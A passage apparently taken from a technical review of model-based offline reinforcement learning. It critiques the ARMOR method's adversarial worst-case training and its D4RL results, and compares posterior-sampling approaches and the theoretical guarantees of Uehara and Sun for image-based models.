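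### Finding the worst model with neural networks

A computer can try every combination of 1,000 models and a few policies, but this is not possible with neural networks, and the 2016 version of the problem is already NP-hard. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore train four networks together: one predicts rewards and next states, two estimate action values, and one represents the policy. Training adjusts the model and value networks to make the policy look worse than the reference while still fitting the data. It adjusts the policy to look better, with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller so that the other networks can keep up.

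The ARMOR experiments use D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots. The safety test pairs a reference policy that imitates an expert with each of 14 datasets from other sources, so the reference often acts in ways the data do not contain. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on any of the 14 datasets and clearly better on 5. When ARMOR learned from the data without the reference, it did worse than the reference on 12 of them.

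"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlap, which is easier to achieve when few runs make the intervals wide. ARMOR also learned its policy as a correction to the reference, so it could stay close to the reference just by keeping the correction small. The experiment shows that the method usually avoids a large loss, but it gives little evidence about rare failures.

In a separate comparison on 21 datasets, the reference was a policy that imitates the data. On the one-legged hopper with mediocre data, ARMOR scored 101.4, compared with 95.4 for MOReL and 28.0 for MOPO. ARMOR used a single model, whereas the other two use ensembles. However, it scored below the published results for imitation on 5 of the 21 datasets. On the hopper with mediocre and expert data, for example, ARMOR scored 103.4 and imitation scored 111.9. The imitation results come from other papers, so those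 policies may differ from ARMOR's references, but they still give reason to doubt that the implementation always meets the theoretical guarantee.

In a further test without adversarial training of the model, which corresponds to the minimum in the objective, scores were often similar, such as 100.4 instead of 101.4 on the hopper with mediocre data. Results became less stable on more varied data. In one case, the score fell from 97.1 to 82.7, and its standard deviation rose from 4.8 to 23.1. Much of the good average performance must therefore come from other parts of the program.

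The safety proof covers the exact solution, but the program differs from it in several ways. It replaces the limit $\alpha$ with a penalty whose weight the user sets, so nobody checks that the true model would stay in the set. The network may also be unable to represent the real dynamics. Finally, training may fail to find the worst model for the new policy. The computed worst-case gain is then too high, and the policy may be worse than the reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee breaks if the adversary is too weak.

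### Worst cases and images in recent work

Some recent methods do not plan for the worst case. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that pessimism prevents a policy from using what a model has learned about unfamiliar situations. Its method instead draws models at random according to how plausible they are. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also drops explicit pessimism. Uehara and Sun had already analysed a method based on posterior sampling in 2021. Their guarantee for it holds on average over the environments considered possible beforehand, so it allows large losses in some of them. That may be acceptable for a robot in a simulator but not for a hospital, which has only one environment.

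For images, the theory is more advanced than the implementations. *Deep SPI* criticises MOPO and MOReL for leaving out representation learning, but this criticism does not apply to Uehara and Sun. They cover models in which the next state depends on the current one only through a hidden variable, such as the position of a ball on a screen. The method has to learn both how this variable changes and what each of its values looks like. Such a model can give two complete images of the ball a probability of one half each, which a model that treats pixels as independent cannot do. The bound then contains the logarithm of the number of candidate descriptions, rather than of the number of possible images.

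Using this guarantee requires finding the worst model among all those that fit the data, with a network large enough to represent the true dynamics. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) credits Uehara and Sun's framework with strong guarantees but describes its practical algorithm as still unexplored. ARMOR's experiments used measurements such as joint positions. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest combining ARMOR with large world models, for which an ensemble would require too much computation, but they did not test this.
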